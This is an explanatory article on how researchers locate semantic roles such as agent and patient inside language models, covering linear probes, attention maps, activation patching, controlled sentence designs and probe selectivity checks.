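# Locating semantic roles in language models with probes, attention maps and causal interventions

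## What semantic roles are and what it means to locate them in a model

A semantic role, also called a thematic role, is the part a participant plays in the event that a sentence describes. In "the lawyer saved the author", the lawyer is the agent, who does the saving, and the author is the patient, to whom the saving happens. The passive sentence "the author was saved by the lawyer" has different word order and grammar but describes the same event, with the same agent and patient. Other common roles are the instrument (the thing an agent uses), the location, and the experiencer, who is aware of an event without necessarily choosing or causing it.

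A language model learns by predicting words in ordinary text, which has no role labels, but information about roles may still end up in the numbers it computes. With open models, researchers can inspect and change any of these numbers, so they can test where this information is and whether anything else the model computes depends on it.

Agent and patient are easy to confuse with subject and object, which are grammatical positions. The lawyer is the subject of the active sentence above and appears in a "by" phrase in the passive one, but is the agent in both. *Events, Participants, and Thematic Roles* (Anderson, 2018) illustrates the difference with "Mina tore the wrapping paper", "A nail tore her skirt" and "The fabric tore". The subject is an agent in the first sentence, an inanimate cause in the second, and the thing that tears in the third.

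The confusion matters in practice because language models' representations strongly reflect grammar. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors that four models produce for whole sentences: BERT (110 million parameters), GPT-2 Small (117 million), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Persimmon (8 billion). In all four, "the lawyer saved the author" was closer to "the author saved the lawyer", which reverses the roles, than to its passive paraphrase. The 117 people who rated such pairs judged the passive paraphrase to be closer. A method that detects subjects could therefore be mistaken for one that detects agents.

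A model also needs to register more than which words occur, since "the lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer" contain the same ones. The sentences differ in binding, the link between each role and its filler (the particular word or entity that has the role).

### Role labels and proto-roles

To look for roles, researchers need labelled sentences, and many of the labels come from PropBank, a corpus in which annotators marked the participants of each verb. Under the *English PropBank Annotation Guidelines* (Bonial, Bonn and colleagues, 2015), ARG0 generally corresponds to the agent and ARG1 to the patient, while labels beginning with ARGM mark modifiers such as time and place. In "Mr. Bush met him privately, in the White House, on Thursday", "Mr. Bush" is ARG0, "him" is ARG1 and "on Thursday" is ARGM-TMP, the label for time. A participant keeps its label when its grammatical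 position changes, so the window is ARG1 both as the object in "John broke the window" and as the subject in "The window broke".

PropBank's ARG0 label covers more than the everyday notion of an agent. Annotators also give it to inanimate causes and to experiencers, such as the person who fears something. The meanings of higher-numbered labels depend on the verb and even on its sense. ARG2 of "leave" is a destination when someone leaves a room and a beneficiary when someone leaves pearls in a will. So a classifier trained on ARG0 learns a category wider than "the one who acts on purpose", and one trained on ARG2 may be learning several roles at once.

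The linguist David Dowty argued in 1991 that the trouble comes from treating roles as sharply bounded. He replaced agent and patient with two proto-roles, which are bundles of properties that a verb's meaning can guarantee its participants have (Levin, 2019, *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'*). The agent properties are acting volitionally, being sentient, causing an event or a change in another participant, moving relative to another participant and, tentatively, existing independently of the event. The patient properties are undergoing a change of state, being causally affected, staying still while another participant moves, measuring out the event's progress (as a lawn does when someone mows it) and, again tentatively, not existing independently of the event.

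A participant can have all, some or none of these properties. The subject of "assassinate" has all the agent properties. The subject of "see" is sentient but need not act on purpose or cause anything. The object of "frighten" has both agent and patient properties, since it is sentient and also changes state.

Dowty used the bundles to predict that the participant with the most agent properties becomes the subject and the one with the most patient properties becomes the object. If he was right, agents and subjects overlap in active sentences because of what the verbs mean, so a larger sample of active sentences will not remove the overlap. His account also allows for a model that has no single "agent" variable, only separate traces of volition, causation and the other properties. Experiments cannot distinguish a single variable from separate traces if they use only verbs such as "save" and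 "punch", where one participant has all the agent properties and the other has all the patient properties.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it in two steps, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write in essence as

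*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + FeedForward(*h*′)

where *h* is the residual stream entering the layer and *h*″ the residual stream leaving it. The formula omits a rescaling step. Because every step is an addition, the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vectors and everything that earlier components have contributed. That is what allows a researcher to remove or replace one contribution and leave the others in place.

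The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from some token positions to others. The feed-forward step consists of many simple units, or neurons, and applies the same transformation at each position separately. Whether "lawyer" is an agent depends on the verb and other words at other positions, so attention has to bring this information together before any position can represent the role. This could happen in many places. Even GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token, and Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

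After the last layer, most of these models turn the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. They work from left to right, so the vector at a given word depends only on that word and earlier ones. BERT, an older design, learned to fill in missing words and takes in the whole sentence at once. This difference determines where a model can represent a role. "The author saved the lawyer" and "the author was saved by the lawyer" are identical up to the word "author", so a left-to-right model produces identical vectors at that word, although the author is the agent in the first sentence and the patient in the second. The distinction can only appear at later positions, so Denning and colleagues examined GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon at the final full stop.

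### Three families of method

A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether the lawyer is the agent, from a model's activations, which are the vectors its components produce. If the probe also works on sentences outside its training set, the activations contain information about that property that a weighted sum can extract.

An attention map shows how strongly one attention head links each token in a sentence to the others. Researchers look for heads whose attention patterns match semantic roles, such as a head that links the verb to its agent in both active and passive sentences.

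A causal intervention changes something inside the model while it runs and measures the effect on the output. Activation patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a run on another sentence, editing shifts an activation in a chosen direction, and ablation removes a component's contribution.

### Four strengths of claim

A researcher who reports finding the agent role "in layer 6" may mean any of four things, each harder to establish than the one before:

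1. A probe can decode the role from the activations of layer 6.
2. A particular head or neuron in layer 6 behaves differently depending on the role.
3. Changing that head or neuron changes output that depends on the role.
4. A specified set of components computes the role by a stated procedure.

Semantic roles are often easy to decode. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token of each sentence. The probes recovered the role with 98.9% accuracy in Qwen3.6-27B, 97.5% in Gemma-3-12B and 97.8% in Gemma-3-27B-IT, where chance is 50%. (The number before "B" is billions of parameters; "IT" marks a model further trained to follow instructions.) But accuracy at that position fell below chance when the test sentences used noun pairs that were not in the probe's training data. High accuracy shows that the information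 is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it, but not that the model uses it. The model uses the information only if changing it changes what the model does.

Information can be decodable from a model's activations without the model using it, and the reverse can also happen. The clearest demonstration comes from an image model. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes. In its last layers, a probe could read the count from the positions of the shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly at the same positions, but replacing the activations there could change the answer from one to two. This is a single small model tested on artificial pictures, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that decodability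 doesn't imply use.

Language models show a milder version of the same gap. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to directions in activation space that strongly affect later computation. Across 50 concepts, the restricted probes detected the concepts nearly as well as ordinary probes and steered the models better, with median improvements of 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Ordinary probes evidently relied in part on directions that have little effect on the models.

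The layer where a probe does best can also be misleading. In the experiments of *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) on cues inserted into a prompt, layer 3 gave the best recovery of the cue only because the activations there were still close to the raw tokens. A role probe could similarly peak at an early layer because it picks up traces of the words "was" and "by".

Claims about particular attention heads or neurons are more specific. Denning and colleagues examined all 144 attention heads of BERT and found some whose attention weights distinguished sentence pairs with matching roles from pairs with reversed roles, across many grammatical constructions. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports neurons that activate selectively for certain roles in very small models, with 0.4 to 57 million transformer parameters. Both results are correlations. Joshi, Mueller and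 colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. A selective neuron, like a successful probe, is evidence only of association, the lowest level. The neuron study also shows why intervention matters, because ablating the agent neurons hurt the performance of the smaller models, as expected, but improved that of the larger ones.

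An intervention supports a causal claim only if it comes with a suitable control. Dawlah and colleagues took a set of directions in the residual stream, each corresponding to a vocabulary word, and removed the ten most active at the noun being tested. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, this cut accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%. Accuracy stayed at 92% on a control task that asked which participant matched a professional cue, and removing a random set of the same size did almost no damage specific to roles. This is good evidence that the model uses something in those directions to answer role questions. The same operation caused no role-specific damage in Qwen3.6-27B. In Gemma-3-12B, it caused none when applied at the end of the sentence, and when applied at the noun it also lowered accuracy on the control task.

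Even a clean causal effect does not show that a component is the only mechanism. Joshi and colleagues point out that activation patching can show that a component is sufficient to shift the output without showing that it is necessary, because other pathways may produce the same effect.

The strongest claim also specifies the procedure the model follows. Researchers use circuits to describe how a behaviour comes about. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph, with components or features as its nodes and the flow of information between them as its edges. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) take a mechanism to be a causal chain from input to output, and they stress that a list of influential components is not enough. In a hypothetical circuit, some attention heads detect "was" followed by a participle and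 mark the clause as passive, others use the mark to choose between the noun before the verb and the noun after "by", and a last group copies the chosen noun into the answer. Flipping the passive mark without changing the nouns should then switch the answer from "lawyer" to "author". If it doesn't, this account of the circuit is wrong.

The wording of published papers often blurs these differences, so the experiment is a better guide to what was found than the verb used to describe it. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported, typically because of verbs such as "encodes". They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

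### Why asking the model does not settle the question

Giving a model a sentence and asking "who is the agent?" tests its behaviour. A correct answer doesn't show where or how the model represents the role, because it is compatible with any layer, any set of heads and almost any procedure.

It is also weak evidence about whether the model represents roles at all. As Denning and colleagues note, the question tests whether a model can interpret the request and the word "agent" as well as whether it has assigned the roles, so a wrong answer has several possible causes. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that models' answers to questions about language were generally worse than judgments derived directly from the probabilities they assign to text. They concluded that a failed prompt cannot show conclusively that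 a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. A right answer can mislead as well: in "the ball was kicked by the boy", common sense picks out the agent without any grammar. (Reversible sentences, whose two participants could plausibly swap roles, remove that shortcut.)

A model's answers can also depend on what else is in the prompt. In *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025) asked models about properties such as volition and change of state. Adding information about these properties to a prompt sometimes made strong models, including GPT-4o, worse at labelling roles, even though their answers about properties and roles were consistent with each other in the way linguistic theory predicts.

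Language models may have no special access to their own workings. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They compared the sentence to which a model assigned higher probability with the one it chose when asked. Both methods gave accurate results, but agreement between them was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-identical model trained from a different random start. These tests concerned grammar and word prediction, so they bear on semantic roles only by analogy.

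Dawlah and colleagues pushed activations in Gemma-3-12B along a direction fitted to a given noun. This raised the log-odds of the model naming that noun as the agent by 0.94, and the opposite push lowered them by 0.99. If the push had altered the binding of nouns to roles, it should also have changed how much the model's answers differed between sentences where the noun was the agent and sentences where it was the patient. That difference barely changed, and it changed no more than when they pushed along the direction for a noun absent from the sentence. The push therefore shifted the model's answer without detectably changing the binding. The result is not conclusive, because a separate check on the strength of their editing method failed in all three models, and a stronger edit might have changed the binding.

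Questions about roles are still useful for measurement. Dawlah and colleagues follow a sentence about a doctor and a nurse with "Who treated someone?", which does not require the word "agent". They compare the probabilities of "doctor" and "nurse" before and after changing something inside the model.

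## Choosing sentences that separate roles from word order, grammar and plausibility

In ordinary English, the agent is usually the first noun in its clause, the grammatical subject, a living thing and the participant more likely to do what the verb describes. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", an example from *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, the dog is all four. A component that responds to any one of these properties will look like an agent detector on most sentences like this.

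Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, measured how well people can identify the agent without grammatical cues. They took subjects, verbs and objects from natural sentences, removed grammatical endings, and showed each verb and its two nouns in random order, as in "chewed bone dog". English speakers identified the agent correctly about 89% of the time, and Russian speakers about 87%. Word order and other grammatical cues are therefore needed in at most 10–15% of such sentences.

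They also trained small neural networks on nearly the same task, giving them only a fixed vector for each word. The networks identified the subject 82% to 91% of the time on three English corpora, even though the nouns came in random order. A role probe could reach similar accuracy on such text from word meanings alone.

Few sentences require grammar to work out who did what to whom. Of the 1,090 English verb-and-noun triples in the study, only 88 had two animate nouns, and some of those still had only one sensible reading, such as "Johnson deployed troops". These counts exclude sentences with pronouns, which made up 85% of the original sample and often show the roles through forms such as "they" and "them".

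In one comparison, grammar without word meanings identified semantic roles nearly as well as the best system. *Unsupervised Induction of Semantic Roles within a Reconstruction-Error Minimization Framework* (2014) includes a baseline that groups the participants in PropBank sentences only by their grammatical relation to the verb. Its groups matched the role labels with an F1 score (a measure of agreement) of 79.5 out of 100, compared with 82.8 for the best system. On German text, the scores were 81.2 and 81.3.

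### Reversible sentences

A sentence is reversible if either participant could plausibly act on the other, as in "The lawyer saved the author" but not "The dog chewed the bone". Pairing a reversible sentence with its reversal controls for every cue that ignores word order and grammar. Both sentences contain the same words, so a rule based on plausibility, animacy or a preference for the word "lawyer" picks the same person as the agent in both and is right for only one of them.

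Any swapped pair has this effect, even one that includes "the bone chewed the dog". Reversible pairs have the advantage that both sentences are normal, so a model's failure on one is harder to attribute to the sentence being strange.

Swapping the nouns does not separate role from word order, because the first noun is the agent in both "the lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer". Separating role from order requires a second grammatical construction, and Denning and colleagues built two sets of sentences that do this to different degrees.

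### The two designs of Denning and colleagues

The first design starts from 94 active sentences, each about an event with two participants. Every base sentence has four variants. For "The lawyer saved the author" they are:

- same roles, same syntax: "The attorney rescued the writer"
- same roles, different syntax: "The author was saved by the lawyer"
- reversed roles, same syntax: "The author saved the lawyer"
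- reversed roles, different syntax: "The attorney was rescued by the writer"

The main comparison is between the passive paraphrase and the active reversal, which both reuse the nouns and verb of the base sentence. The near-synonym variants are imperfect controls, because new words also move the vectors apart.

The paraphrase adds "was" and "by" to the base sentence, while the reversal only reorders its words, so a similarity score could partly reflect sentence length or the added words. The set also lacks "The lawyer was saved by the author", the passive reversal in the original words. Anyone reusing the sentences for probes or patching should add it.

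Denning and colleagues also point out that a classifier can tell whether two sentences share their roles from the order of the nouns and the presence of "by", without representing roles at all. Their second design, meant to prevent this, has 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, divided into 50 sets of 24. Each set uses 12 structures, each in two versions with the giver and the recipient exchanged.

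The structures are active or passive, and simple or cleft. A cleft moves one participant to the front, as in "It was the man who...". The structures also use one of two dative forms, the double-object "gave the woman the milk" or the prepositional "gave the milk to the woman". The man is always the agent in the table. The "by" rule is to choose the person after "by" or, if there is no "by", the first person mentioned.

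| Structure | Sentence | Is the first person the agent? | Is the "by" rule right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, double object, simple | The man gave the woman the milk. | Yes | Yes |
| Active, double object, subject cleft | It was the man who gave the woman the milk. | Yes | Yes |
| Active, double object, direct-object cleft | It was the milk that the man gave the woman. | Yes | Yes |
| Active, prepositional, simple | The man gave the milk to the woman. | Yes | Yes |
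| Active, prepositional, subject cleft | It was the man who gave the milk to the woman. | Yes | Yes |
| Active, prepositional, direct-object cleft | It was the milk that the man gave to the woman. | Yes | Yes |
| Active, prepositional, indirect-object cleft | It was the woman who the man gave the milk to. | No | No |
| Passive, double object, simple | The woman was given the milk by the man. | No | Yes |
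| Passive, double object, indirect-object cleft | It was the woman who was given the milk by the man. | No | Yes |
| Passive, prepositional, simple | The milk was given to the woman by the man. | No | Yes |
| Passive, prepositional, direct-object cleft | It was the milk that was given to the woman by the man. | No | Yes |
| Passive, prepositional, indirect-object cleft | It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man. | No | Yes |

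Denning and colleagues call the woman the patient here. The more usual label is recipient, since the milk is transferred to her, so results from this set concern agents and recipients.

The "by" rule picks the right agent in 11 of the 12 structures, so their claim that no global trick can solve the set is too strong. Their classifiers had to judge whether two sentences share the same roles, and the rule gets this right for 55 of the 66 possible pairings of different structures, or 83%. An average accuracy near that level would be weak evidence of role representation. Accuracy broken down by structure is more informative, because the rule fails on exactly the 11 pairings that include the active indirect-object cleft.

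They made the test harder in two ways. They trained each classifier on 10 structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 ways of choosing two. They also left out pairs of sentences with the same structure. Such pairs always have reversed roles, so a classifier could have learned to infer different roles from matching structures.

### Which design defeats which shortcut

The next table shows the results of applying common shortcuts to both designs. The counts cover the base sentence and its four variants for the first design, and either the 12 structures or all 24 sentences for the second.

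| Shortcut | First design | Second design | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person mentioned is the agent | Right in 3 of 5 | Right in 6 of 12 | Passives, in both designs |
| The subject is the agent | Right in 3 of 5 | Right in 7 of 12 | Passives, in both designs |
| The "by" rule | Right in 5 of 5 | Right in 11 of 12 | Neither design; it takes more sentences where the rule fails |
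| One noun (or its synonym) is always the agent | Right in 3 of 5 at most | Right in 12 of 24 | Both role assignments of every structure, as in the second design |
| The more plausible doer is the agent | Right in 3 of 5 at most | Right in 12 of 24 | The same, with two people who could each do the action |
| Sentence length | Separates passives from actives | Says nothing about who the agent is | Both role assignments of every structure, as in the second design |

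A good set of sentences can make simple rules fail often enough to be noticed, and can test whether whatever the model uses extends to structures and words outside the training data. It cannot rule out every rule based on grammar, because grammar is the only cue to the roles in a reversible sentence, for people as well as models, and a rule that takes enough grammar into account is role assignment.

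The choice of nouns matters as much as the choice of constructions. Dawlah and colleagues crossed a noun's role with its position in four constructions (active and passive, cleft, relative clause and dative), which gave 2,400 sentences per model, but they used only three noun pairs (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger). With so few nouns, a probe can do well by learning how these particular nouns appear in each role, which may be part of why their probes did badly on unfamiliar pairs at the end of the sentence. Fifty noun pairs in a few sentences each would support a general claim about roles better than three pairs in hundreds.

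### What interventions require

Activation patching needs a second prompt to supply or receive the replacement activations. This prompt can be made by adding random noise to the vectors of key words, or by swapping those words for similar ones of the same token length. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. When they patched the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on a factual recall task, the peak effect was two to five times as large with noise as with swapped words. They recommend swapping words, as role reversal does, because noise may push the model into states that normal text never produces.

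The token positions in the two prompts also have to correspond. Swapping the nouns of an active sentence never changes the total number of tokens, but it can shift the words between them. If "lawyer" is one token and the other noun is two, the verb moves by one position, and patching at the verb inserts part of a noun instead. The simplest remedy is to use only nouns that are single tokens in every model in the study, since tokenizers differ. Dawlah and colleagues checked their nouns with the Qwen and Gemma tokenizers. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) lists 16 nouns that are single tokens in Pythia-1B, including "doctor", "farmer", "author", "teacher" and "pilot".

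An active sentence and its passive paraphrase will not line up even then, because the passive is longer. One option is to match only a few labelled positions, such as the agent noun, the verb and the final full stop. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) generalises this with a schema that divides every prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can then both count as a single "subject" position, with token scores added together within each span.

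Ignoring positions is riskier, because positive and negative effects can cancel when scores are summed over positions. Haklay and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Cancellation changed 17% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, compared with only 4% when they used different samples of the data.

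*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) matches fixed section markers in long prompts and interpolates the positions between them. This method works better for long, heavily formatted prompts than for seven-word sentences, where an error of one position can select a verb instead of a noun.

Finally, the model's output has to depend on the role. Hardly anything in the text after "The lawyer saved the author." need depend on who saved whom. That is why Dawlah and colleagues add their question "Who treated someone?", followed by the first word of an answer, "The". They score the next token as:

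ℓ = log( *P*(doctor) / *P*(lawyer) )

A positive value means that the model favours the doctor. Because the formula uses only the next token, each noun has to be a single token. It also requires a definite wrong answer, which a role swap supplies and random noise does not. In their worked example the values are:

- "The doctor treated the lawyer": +8.75
- "The lawyer was treated by the doctor": +8.37
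- "The doctor was treated by the lawyer": −1.00
- "The lawyer treated the doctor": −2.38

The sign is right every time, but the sentences are less reversible than they look. The four values would average about zero if the model had no preference between the nouns, but they average +3.4. This is a preference for "doctor" of roughly 30 to 1 regardless of role, presumably because doctors treat people for a living. Subtracting the average for the patient sentences from the average for the agent sentences removes this constant preference and leaves a role effect of about 10.3. The average of all the values can also be used to test whether a new set of sentences is reversible.

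Some prompts test roles without asking a question. *What BERT is not* (2019) has the model predict the next word in contexts such as "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had", where "served" is a good next word, and in versions that swap the customer and the waitress, where it is a poor one. The prediction depends on the roles only because waitresses serve customers and not the other way round, so the test mixes role assignment with knowledge of typical events. With fully reversible sentences, a question is hard to avoid. Requiring single-word answers also reduced this set from 120 sentences to 88.

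### The cost of keeping only correct answers

Researchers often discard items that the model gets wrong. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) uses pairs of prompts that differ in a preposition, and keeps only the pairs where the model predicted the right word in both versions. That left about 6,000 to 8,000 pairs for each of the four models, which have 14 million to 1 billion parameters. This filtering is sensible because when the model answers wrongly, there is no successful role assignment to trace.

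One drawback of keeping only the items a model answers correctly is that different models are then tested on different items. Before any intervention, Qwen3.6-27B answered 79% of Dawlah and colleagues' role questions correctly, Gemma-3-12B 88% and Gemma-3-27B-IT 99%. The filter would remove about a fifth of the items for Qwen and almost none for the larger Gemma.

Filtering out sentences that the model gets wrong can also bring back the shortcuts that the design removed. If a model tends to fail on sentences in which the lawyer treats the doctor, dropping them leaves a set in which the doctor is usually the agent, and noun identity predicts the role again. Keeping or dropping whole sets of matched sentences, as Aljaafari and colleagues do with their pairs, avoids this.

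A mechanism may look simpler than it is when studied only on prompts the model gets right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested several proposed circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. When they replaced the activations outside each circuit with averages, the circuits agreed with the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Restoring omitted attention heads at particular positions in one circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. A study of correct answers alone would have had little reason to include those heads, even though they affect what the model does.

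Adding errors to the data only partly solves the problem. For Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) on a set of science questions, 38% of the examples that Zhang and colleagues used to find the circuit were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections preserved 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. It is therefore better to report results for right and wrong answers separately. This can take a lot of data, as their test set of 26,000 indirect-object prompts contained only 225 errors.

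### A checklist and a complete set

1. Choose two people who could each do the action. To check, show volunteers the verb and both nouns in random order, as Mahowald and colleagues did, and keep the items on which they split about evenly.
2. Write every structure in both role assignments, with the same nouns and verb.
3. Vary word order and the presence of "by" independently, so that the two together do not reveal the agent.
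4. Use dozens of noun pairs and several verbs, including some like "see" and "frighten" that separate the proto-role properties.
5. Keep some noun pairs, verbs and whole structures for testing only, and report accuracy for each structure.
6. Confirm that each noun is a single token in every model.
7. Ask about the agent in half the trials and the patient in the other half, so that a component that merely promotes one noun does not pass for a role component.
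8. Record accuracy before filtering, and drop whole sets instead of single sentences.

The set below follows these rules using one pair of nouns, "teacher" and "pilot". Both are single tokens in Pythia-1B and in the Qwen and Gemma models that Dawlah and colleagues studied.

| Structure | The teacher is the agent | The pilot is the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The teacher pushed the pilot. | The pilot pushed the teacher. |
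| Passive | The pilot was pushed by the teacher. | The teacher was pushed by the pilot. |
| Active object cleft | It was the pilot who the teacher pushed. | It was the teacher who the pilot pushed. |
| Passive cleft | It was the teacher who the pilot was pushed by. | It was the pilot who the teacher was pushed by. |

The two sentences in each row have the same length and aligned positions, so they can serve as a patching pair. The first person mentioned is the agent in half of the structures with "by" and in half of those without it. A rule that labels the noun after "by" as the agent is right only half the time, because no noun follows "by" in the passive cleft, and falling back on the nearest or the last person gives the wrong answer there.

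Each sentence is followed by "Who pushed someone?" or "Who was pushed?" and then "The". The measurement compares the probabilities of "teacher" and "pilot" as the next word. In a left-to-right model, the words read so far don't determine the roles until late in the clefts, because "It was the pilot who the teacher" can continue with either person doing the pushing.

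## Training a linear probe for roles and checking what it has found

To fit a linear probe, a researcher runs the model with its weights fixed, saves the activation vector at one token and one layer for every sentence, and trains a classifier on the saved vectors. With two possible labels, the probe is

*P*(agent) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the saved vector, *w* is a vector of weights of the same length, *b* is a single number, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels. For more than two labels, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use softmax(*Ah* + *b*). The matrix *A* has one row of weights per label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one.

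A vector from GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers, and a linear classifier with that many weights can fit almost any labelling of 700 sentences, including a random one. Only accuracy on new sentences is therefore evidence that the probe has found roles, and this evidence is stronger the more the new sentences differ from the training sentences.

### The procedure

1. Pick a token at which the roles are settled. In BERT this can be the noun itself. In a left-to-right model it is usually the final full stop, or a verb that comes after both participants.
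2. Train a separate probe at every layer, including layer 0, which holds the word vectors before any attention. At a noun, layer 0 shows how far the word alone predicts the label.
3. Choose the label. A probe can predict the role of a given noun, the noun that fills a given role, or whether two sentences assign the same roles. These are different problems for a linear classifier, and a model's vectors may support one of them and not another.
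4. Split the sentences. A random split leaves the same nouns and structures on both sides, so it tests only new combinations. Keeping whole structures for testing shows whether the probe depends on particular constructions, and keeping noun pairs for testing shows whether it depends on particular words.
5. Penalise large weights. Set the strength of the penalty, and pick the best layer, on a separate validation set. Picking the best of 32 layers on the test set overstates the result.
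6. Repeat everything with control labels and with an untrained copy of the model.

A probe can test for role information even if its training labels don't mention roles. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) describes logistic probes trained on the verb's representation at every layer of GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. The probes predict whether the verb suits its context, including contexts where the two participants have been swapped. To succeed on the swapped contexts, a model must encode which noun has which role by the time it processes the verb. It must also encode who typically does what, so a failure could mean that either kind of information is missing.

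### Roles by layer in BERT

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) mapped eight kinds of linguistic label onto the layers of BERT. For semantic roles, the classifier received only the vectors for the verb and one participant, so any information about their relationship had to come from BERT. The classifier was a small neural network, slightly more powerful than a linear probe.

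They located each kind of label in two ways. One classifier saw a weighted mixture of all layers and learned the weights *s*ₗ itself, which gives an average layer:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · *s*ₗ

They also trained a series of classifiers, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score. On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles, and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The general order was the same in BERT-large (24 layers) and BERT-base (12 layers).

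Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network, so the common summary of this ordering, "syntax early, semantics late", is only approximate. For Dowty's proto-role properties, the learned weights were close to uniform across layers. The largest gains in score came early, often within the first seven layers of BERT-large, although the learned weights were higher for layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow cues that are enough for easy examples.

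Individual sentences could also depart from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled Toronto as a place. They then identified it as the thing "smoked" (ARG1), and only afterwards relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team. The role was therefore settled before the entity type, which is supposedly a simpler property.

Ordinary text contains many of these easy examples. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, therefore probed BERT and GPT-2 on sentences where word meanings suggest the wrong role. They used natural sentences with inanimate subjects or animate objects, and made others by swapping the subject and object, as in "The onion chopped the chef". The early layers mostly reflected the words themselves, so "onion" looked like an object wherever it appeared.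 In later layers, word order was crucial to how the models represented such nouns. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023) reuses 486 of the natural sentences and their swapped versions, and likewise describes BERT as reliable on such cases only in its higher layers.

A role probe that peaks early on natural text may therefore be reading word meanings. The swapped sentences remove that explanation, but their labels were subject and object, so a probe could pass without any information about agents. (Conia and Navigli devoted a 2022 study to probing for predicate-argument structure, the pattern of participants that belongs to a verb.)

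### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task from almost any vectors that identify the words. Hewitt and Liang's check is a control task, which keeps the vectors and the type of probe but replaces the labels with random ones. Each word receives one random label and keeps it in every sentence, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

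Suppose a coin toss assigns "lawyer" to class 1 and "author" to class 2, regardless of their roles in the sentence. A probe that scores 95% on real roles and 90% on the coin-toss labels has a selectivity of 5 points. A probe that scores 93% and 60% has a selectivity of 33 points and is better evidence, despite its lower accuracy on real roles.

Hewitt and Liang's own figures are for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model older than BERT:

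| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes perform almost equally well on the real task but differ greatly in how well they memorise. Making a probe smaller or training it on fewer sentences reduced memorisation with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of the input during training, did not reliably help the probes with hidden layers.

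Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Word identity was probably easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe predict both real and random labels.

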